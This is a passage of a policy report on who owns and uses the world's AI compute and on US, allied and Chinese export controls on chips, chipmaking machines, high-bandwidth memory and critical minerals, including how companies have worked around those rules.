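Epoch AI then runs the model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median. The split between individual hyperscalers is the least reliable part, because it relies on a few analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024. The hyperscalers' combined share is more reliable, because Nvidia's statements limit how far it can be wrong.

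The estimate for CoreWeave is firmer. The company has disclosed its number of GPUs for earlier years and its power capacity for every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI infers from these figures that CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the chips in use would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, compared with the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

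Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. CoreWeave had about 4% and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about 3%. The remaining sixth or so belonged to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and firms such as Tesla.

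As of late November 2026, the hyperscaler series ended with the last quarter of 2025, and newer evidence is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. But shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which equals a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Google no longer gets every TPU, however. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth, and Epoch AI expected it to take 10–20% of the year's production.

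### How large is China's share?

Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 18%, depending on what researchers count. The figures below come from Epoch AI's ownership data and three other sources. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* converts the ownership data into electric power, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* makes estimates from customs data, and *US Takes Over 70% of Global AI Computing Power* (Ho, 2026) is a Taiwanese news report on the customs estimates.

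| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the chips that Chinese companies own | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Number of AI chips in China | About 18% | Ho |

China's share looks larger when measured by electric power than by computing capacity because its chips are less efficient. If they account for 11.5% of the power capacity but only about 5% of the computing capacity, they need more than twice as much electricity per operation as chips elsewhere. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with earlier US limits, performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations as an H100 but can draw 400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. Planners need the figure in watts to connect data centres to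 the grid, but it is misleading for comparing AI capacity. Measuring in H100-equivalents also understates the H20's capability, because its memory is faster than the H100's.

Counting smuggled chips would raise China's share of ownership considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would bring China's share to between 8% and 9%, while adding the low or high end of the range would bring it to just under 7% or about 13%, respectively. The median result is close to the customs-based 10%, but the two estimates cover different periods, so the agreement may be partly luck.

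Reassigning smuggled chips to China would barely change the hyperscalers' 71% share. Epoch AI assumes that these chips came mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they would be subtracted from the share that belongs to smaller owners.

The ownership data also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Including the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and installed for itself would add to the hyperscalers' share, while including chips from smaller Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would add to China's. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat data on Chinese AI computing as a lower bound because so much of that computing is hidden.

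These figures also exclude the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Cloud providers do not publish that amount, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026. The 5% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what Chinese companies can use.

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Researchers can track the chips this way because nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan. Ho reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

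### Who uses the chips

Owning chips and using them are different businesses, and the best-known AI developers mostly do the second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
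|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

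OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so rented chips provide close to half of the five developers' combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. OpenAI's computing capacity is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed its total power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

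The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That conclusion depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them, based on the September estimates. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the developers' share was just over half. Neither share includes the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers.

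In 2026 the distinction between owners and renters of AI chips became less clear. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its successor. SpaceXAI therefore supplies computing power to a direct competitor, as Google already did. Anthropic is also becoming an owner through its TPU order.

### Growth of the total

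According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The total stock tripled in 2025 and has since grown slightly more slowly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li puts the stock's annual growth at 2.6-fold. The capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than the stock because new chips have improved by more than their 8-bit speed suggests.

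At that pace, about 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. A rule that covered only new sales would apply to most AI compute within a year, even if nobody could trace the older chips. Ownership shares can also change quickly, so a regulator's figures from the end of 2025 could be badly out of date.

### Barriers to entry and ties between companies

The OECD finds few suppliers and high entry barriers at every level of AI infrastructure. Cloud computing is a partial exception for companies with a lot of money. Oracle's capital spending rose from about $7 billion in 2023 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, and it became one of Nvidia's five largest customers. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and about 520,000 three years later. Nvidia has helped smaller cloud companies by investing in them, partly to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers.

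The ties between cloud companies and AI developers are harder to judge. A cloud company typically invests in a developer, which then spends much of the money on that company's computing services. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission found that some of the contracts in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic required such spending. The OECD is concerned that these partnerships could shut out rivals while staying below the size at which companies must notify regulators of a merger. It also warns that a powerful supplier could bundle its products to put competitors at a disadvantage.

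So far the largest developers have been able to add suppliers. OpenAI now rents computing capacity from Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Smaller developers have less bargaining power and may find it harder to leave a cloud provider that has invested in them. The OECD found that competition authorities had taken little action by late 2025, though some investigations were under way.

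The OECD also sees a growing risk of collusion as parts of the industry mature and their products become interchangeable. Collusion has happened before in memory chips, where Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices.

### What few owners mean for regulators and for everyone else

Ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated than their manufacture. It scores roughly 1,200 to 1,600 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, depending on how Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle divide their combined share of about 35%, while high-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900. But the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI are all American and own about 78% of the total, so grouping owners by country, as with the South Korean memory makers, gives an index of more than 6,000.

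This makes supervision fairly easy for the US government. It could learn about most of the world's AI compute by requiring seven companies to report which chips they own, including those they keep abroad, and who rents them. It would learn less from these reports about what customers do with the chips, which is why cloud companies matter as gatekeepers. The reports would also not cover the smaller Asian companies through which most smuggled chips appear to pass.

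Other governments have less control over AI chips. They can regulate data centres on their own territory, but the chips inside often belong to a company that must also follow US orders. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, and Europe 2031 forecasts that its share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to just over 5% by 2031. It argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of compute. This argument is more convincing if European companies own the chips, but the forecast counts all data centres in Europe, whoever owns them.

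Some countries are trying to acquire their own computing power. Nvidia calls this business "sovereign AI" and says it provided 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These countries are less independent than the name suggests, because private companies own most of the chips and Nvidia still has to supply them.

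Companies and universities without chips have to rent them, and the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists. The OECD suggests that competition authorities could argue for publicly funded computing centres. These would help the researchers who got access, but while chip factories are running close to capacity, each chip a government buys makes another customer wait.

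## Controls on chipmaking machines, foundries, memory and minerals

Limits on exporting finished AI chips to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could make equally good chips themselves or order them from TSMC. The United States therefore also restricts exports of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and limits which orders foundries may accept. It needs other governments' help, because the most advanced lithography machines are Dutch, most of the memory is South Korean and the leading foundry is Taiwanese. China has responded with export controls on minerals that all these industries use.

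### Machines, parts and servicing

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019. The disputes now concern its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, especially the immersion models, which sharpen the image by projecting it through a thin layer of water. A factory can split one pattern over several exposures on these machines to print finer detail than a single exposure allows. This takes longer and causes more defects, but SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei this way.

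Each exposure has to line up with the one before, so regulators classify immersion lithography machines partly by overlay, the size of the alignment error. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require export licences for those with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October the United States set a limit of 2.4 nanometres for machines going to advanced Chinese factories. The American limit covered two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, that did not need a Dutch licence. For most of the next year, ASML therefore needed American permission to ship them to those factories. The Netherlands ended that arrangement in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for both models.

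Factories also need machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make many of these, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is their main rival. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Its rules do not mention China, but they leave it out of the 42 friendly destinations for which exporters can skip most of the paperwork.

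A chipmaking machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as it runs, which gives governments some control over machines already in China. Since October 2022, US citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip factories there, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days of the rule. The Netherlands and Japan license particular goods, but neither has a similar general restriction on its citizens' work for Chinese factories.

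A factory could also get around a limit on new machines by buying one that falls just short of the limit and upgrading it later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) closed this gap on the US side by controlling equipment, software and know-how that improve the resolution or overlay of DUV machines.

Some US machine controls depend on what the receiving factory makes, so the definition of an advanced chip determines which factories they cover. For DRAM, the memory from which HBM is built, BIS had taken its figures from an industry roadmap's description of "18-nanometre" chips, but it then found that real chips of that class were less dense than the roadmap's theoretical model. In January 2025 it widened the definition, which brought in memory factories that had fallen outside it a month earlier. It raised the maximum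 size of a memory cell from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowered the minimum density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added any die with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used in stacked memory.

Less advanced Chinese factories can still buy some American equipment under a licence exception with strict conditions, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues concurrent rules*, a summary of the December 2024 changes by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The exception preserves some sales for US toolmakers. But etching and deposition tools often work for both older and newer chips, so BIS has to trust that a factory licensed for older chips will not use them to make newer ones.

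### Memory, and how US law reaches a Korean factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added HBM to the control list in December 2024. The test is memory bandwidth density, which is the speed of a stack divided by its area. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for China, and every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded that. Only Micron, the smallest of the three big suppliers, is American, so the control depends on the foreign direct product rule. It would apply as follows to an HBM3 stack that SK Hynix made in South Korea for a Chinese chip designer:

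1. The stack transfers 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 square millimetres. Its density is about 6.8, more than three times the limit.
2. SK Hynix's factory uses American machines to etch, deposit and inspect the layers. Major components of the plant are therefore direct products of US technology, and the stack is subject to US rules even if it contains no American part.
3. The buyer is in China, so SK Hynix needs a BIS licence, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

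SK Hynix could in theory ignore the rule, but BIS can fine foreign companies and cut off their supply of American machines, parts and software. No advanced memory factory could run for long without these supplies, so the rule binds SK Hynix even though it has no other reason to obey Washington.

The HBM control has two weaknesses. BIS announced it on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance until the end of the month, and Chinese companies had been stockpiling since the summer in anticipation. The rule also exempts HBM that is already joined to a processor, and classifies the unit by the processor's performance instead. This exemption spares BIS from having to control many ordinary products, but it also allows someone to attach HBM to a cheap, weak processor, export the unit legally and have the buyer remove the memory.

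The same package of rules extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries on the understanding that they would apply their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia did not get the exemption, so machines built in Southeast Asia for advanced Chinese factories need US licences. The exemption was a compromise that avoided a dispute with Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments Washington most needed, and left them to decide how strict to be.

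### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when an earlier version of the foreign direct product rule took effect. In October 2024, TechInsights analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had received the order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

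*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies and performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 80% as many as an H100. If each of the 2 million chips was a single die, they were enough for a million 910Cs, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents before losses in packaging. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. A single failure at a foundry may therefore have given China more computing power than years of smuggling finished chips.

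TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the US and Taiwanese governments. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made with 7-nanometre or newer processes unless it had a licence. In January 2025 BIS put 16 companies, including Sophgo, on the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. In April 2025 the press reported that the US investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

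TSMC could have missed the connection without being careless. BIS acknowledges that a foundry may find it hard to work out a chip's performance from the design files, and that its contract may forbid it to analyse them. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never see the finished product. BIS's warning threshold was also too high. Since 2023 it had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. For those chips, a foundry could rely on little except the customer's word.

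### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS's answer, in January 2025, was to reverse the burden of proof. The foundry due diligence rule applies to any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful AI chips, and that its designer intended it for a data centre. If the presumption stands, all the licence requirements for those chips apply. The rule offers three ways to overcome it:

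| Who vouches for the chip | Condition | For designers in the affected countries since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for "authorised" status | Open |
| The foundry | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, and confirms that it is below the transistor limit | Closed |
| A packaging company | BIS has approved the company, which confirms that the chip is below the transistor limit | Closed |

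**Designers.** The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. US agencies chose them based on each company's record on export controls, its ownership and its history of buying advanced chips. An unlisted designer can count as authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies. Neither the designer nor its parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself in a questionnaire, which covers, for example, whether the company looks legitimate, whether it appears on a US screening list and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry passes this information on to BIS every quarter, with a description of the chips and the number sold.

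BIS meant authorised status for chip designers to be temporary. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer is authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extra time to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. Small companies will find the application harder than Nvidia did because they have less of a track record and fewer lawyers.

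**The transistor limit.** A foundry or approved packager can clear a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Under the BIS rule, the foundry calculates the number by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for every die in the package. At 90 million per square millimetre, which is typical of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the 30 billion limit allows 333 square millimetres of silicon. A designer cannot lower the figure by leaving part of the die empty or by dividing the processor into several dies in one package. Most phone processors are well under the limit. Apple's A17 Pro, for example, has 19 billion transistors.

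Transistor count is a cruder measure than total processing performance (TPP), and it will catch some large chips that have nothing to do with AI. But a foundry can check the count because it knows its own process and the size of the die, whereas a customer can lie about a chip's speed.

The foundry does not always see the final package, so the rule also allows confirmation from one of 24 approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The South Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that Samsung and five other South Korean companies are on the list, and that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor routes.

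### What the November 2026 rule closed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), best known for its limits on renting compute to Chinese companies, also closed both transistor routes to some designers. The change affects a designer that is located in one of the following places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there:

- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which contain countries that raise US concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. They include China, Russia and much of the Middle East.
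- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because it sees a high risk of diversion there.

Under the 2025 criteria, a company headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia cannot be an authorised designer, because neither country is in Country Group A:1 or A:5. It needs either approval from BIS or a licence. A designer with a Chinese parent cannot apply for approval, so it needs a licence.

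ETNews says the change responds to a form of evasion in which a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, divides a design so that each chip stays below the transistor limit, and orders the chips from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. Even an honest foundry would clear those orders, because each chip is below the limit. The new rule instead treats the designer's location and ownership as the warning sign.

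This test is blunt because it covers every independent chip designer in Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil, including those that make chips for cars or network equipment with modern processes. Oddly, KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil are on the original list of approved packagers, but a designer in either country can no longer rely on their assurances. ETNews reports concern that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers will lose business as a result. The loss should be limited, since most of the large companies that order advanced chips are American or Taiwanese. A company trying to evade the rule could move its shell company to a country the rule does not name, but it would also have to hide its Chinese parent.

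The presumption has less force for designers elsewhere than BIS first intended. The original rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which the government never enforced and the November rule formally removed. According to Morrison Foerster, the destination-based licence requirements now cover the three D groups and the five added countries.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, aims to close the gap between American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. Republican and Democratic senators introduced it in April 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls,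 according to *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Supporters can point out that, under the present system, a foreign competitor may take over the business when the United States bars its own companies from selling a tool or servicing a factory. The American company then loses revenue, and the Chinese factory still gets its machine. US toolmakers have complained about this for years and generally prefer controls that bind their rivals too.

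ASML would lose the most under the MATCH Act. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk because the bill would stop the company from selling or servicing machines in China. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), which adds that the bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in 2024 that US restrictions on the company had become more about economics than security. Toolmakers also warn that a ban would give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy domestic substitutes.

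Allied governments object mainly to losing control over their own exports. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on exports, and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expressed serious concerns five days later, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. At the same event, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that Europe should stand by a member state under economic pressure, without naming the United States. People's Daily is Chinese state media and has an interest in a quarrel between allies, but the statements were public and match the Dutch government's position in the European press.

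The United States could probably enforce such a law against ASML, because ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. A ban on servicing would take effect faster than a ban on sales, because it would cover the hundreds of machines that Chinese factories already have. But the EUV ban, which matters more for AI chips, depends on a Dutch licensing decision and on Dutch officials' willingness to share information. Forcing the Netherlands to act on older machines could make it less cooperative on the newer ones.

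As of early December, the bill was part of the annual US defence bill, but it was uncertain whether it would stay there. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and that Congress might postpone it until 2027 if lawmakers could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

### China's controls on minerals

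China's leverage comes from refining. It produces almost all the world's newly refined gallium, most of its germanium and around 90% of its refined rare earths, a group of 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Makers of AI hardware use gallium in power supplies and optical-link lasers, and germanium in optical fibre. Rare-earth magnets drive the precision motors in chipmaking machines. AI processors are made of silicon, so a Chinese embargo would affect the equipment in data centres and chip factories before it affected the chips.

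China's basic tool for controlling mineral exports is the export licence. An exporter tells the Ministry of Commerce what it wants to ship, who will use it and for what purpose, and the ministry can approve, refuse or delay the application. Gallium and germanium have required licences for all destinations since August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its HBM control, China banned exports of both metals to the United States in principle. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the clause imposing the ban also covers antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and requires stricter checks on graphite.

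China used its rare-earth controls more forcefully in 2025. In April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Approvals came slowly, and by June carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had stopped some production lines for lack of magnets. The delays gave Beijing something to bargain with in trade talks, but they also hurt countries that had no part in the dispute.

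On 9 October 2025 China expanded the system to five more rare earths and to goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The ministry would have judged applications case by case if the product was for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory or the machines that produce them. Under a literal reading of the rule, ASML might have needed Beijing's permission to ship a machine from the Netherlands to Intel in Arizona. The design closely resembles the foreign direct product rule, which China has long condemned. But China had much less experience than the United States in enforcing such a rule, and tracing tiny amounts of rare earths through a machine with thousands of suppliers would have been very hard.

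The 0.1% rule never took effect. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the October measures for a year. The United States in turn suspended its Affiliates Rule, as described in Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). That rule had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms since 29 September. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 November 2026.

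When the year ended, both governments extended the arrangement by about two months instead of settling it:

| Measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology | 10 January 2027 |
| The US Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 27 January 2027 |

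China announced the rare-earth extension on 9 November, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect the same day and also ends on 10 January, so neither side gives up its leverage for longer than the other. The gallium extension followed on 24 November. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said it roughly matched the length of the wider trade truce.

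The suspensions cover only some of China's export controls. China has required licences for gallium and germanium since 2023 and for seven rare earths since April 2025, and it still does, so it can slow shipments without announcing anything new. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on exports to US military users also remains.

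Other countries can reduce this dependence faster for some minerals than for others. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so existing refineries elsewhere could add equipment to recover it. They mostly stopped recovering it because Chinese gallium was cheaper. Separating the heavier rare earths takes specialised plants and skills that few companies outside China have. A buyer can also stockpile gallium, unlike the servicing of a lithography machine, and a small warehouse can hold several years' supply.

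## Export licences for finished AI chips

Controls on finished chips are the best-known part of US policy towards China's AI industry, and the part that has changed direction most often. Between 2022 and 2026 the US government twice tightened the definition of a controlled chip, announced a worldwide licensing system and dropped it, banned one chip made for China and then allowed it again, and created a way to export a much faster one.

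### How a chip gets its classification

An exporter starts with the chip's TPP and performance density. Since 2023 the control list has sorted chips for data centres into two classes:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

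A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls outside both classes if its TPP is below 4,800, so most gaming cards need no licence.

The exporter then checks the destination, the recipient, its ultimate parent and the end use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter looks for an exception. For shipments to China, the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which dates from 2023, covers 3A090.b chips and the most powerful gaming cards, but not the main data-centre chips. The exporter notifies BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS either lets the sale go ahead or asks for a full application.

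An exporter that doesn't qualify for a licence exception applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Much of the change since 2025 has been in the review policies for these applications and in the list of countries. The thresholds in the table have stayed the same.

### Chips made to fit the rules

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, required a licence for China only if a chip had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 without changing the processor and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, calculated at full speed but exchanged 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

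The connection test made sense as a limit on training, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and added performance density. The new rule kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as the National Law Review notes, so it still applied to ordinary companies as well as the military. Nvidia answered with three more chips, each just below a different limit:

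| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No: TPP is just under 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | No: density is just under 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | No: TPP is just under 1,600 |

The density limit made the workaround expensive, because Nvidia makes the H20 from the same large die as the H100 but switches off most of its computing power. But neither TPP nor performance density measures memory. The H20's memory is faster, so it can read 80 gigabytes of model weights in about 20 milliseconds, compared with 24 for the H100. The H20 therefore passed the export test despite being better than the restricted H100 at producing tokens for a single user.

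### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips freely, with some paperwork. Licence applications for China and the other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and India, each got an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that met US security standards could build beyond that allowance.

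The allowance would have made it harder to divert chips through third countries, because it would have capped how many chips even a dishonest buyer could order. It also implied that the United States did not fully trust most of the world. Industry and US partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

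The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations, however, which caused confusion for a year and a half. The rule had rewritten parts of the 2023 controls, so exporters could not be sure which of the older requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes one ambiguity, over the headquarters test, which BIS settled only on 31 May 2026.

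### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way without publishing a rule. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, which closed the gap that the thresholds had left. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

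The government reversed itself in July and said it would grant the licences. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Critics objected that a payment would not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security, and that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25%. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

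### Conditions for selling H200s to China

The rule that put this into effect, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 15 January 2026, replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000. To get the easier review, the exporter must show that:

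- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the sale will not take foundry capacity away from chips for the United States;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what American users have received since it went on sale;
- neither the buyer nor anyone who uses the chips remotely is a military or intelligence body, or on the Entity List;
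- the buyer has physical security and checks its own customers' identities, and the application lists any remote users in or from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The 50% cap is looser than it looks because it is based on all deliveries to American users since the chip's launch, so it never falls. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to American users, it can send 500,000 to China. But the formula discourages making more special chips for China, since a new model with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

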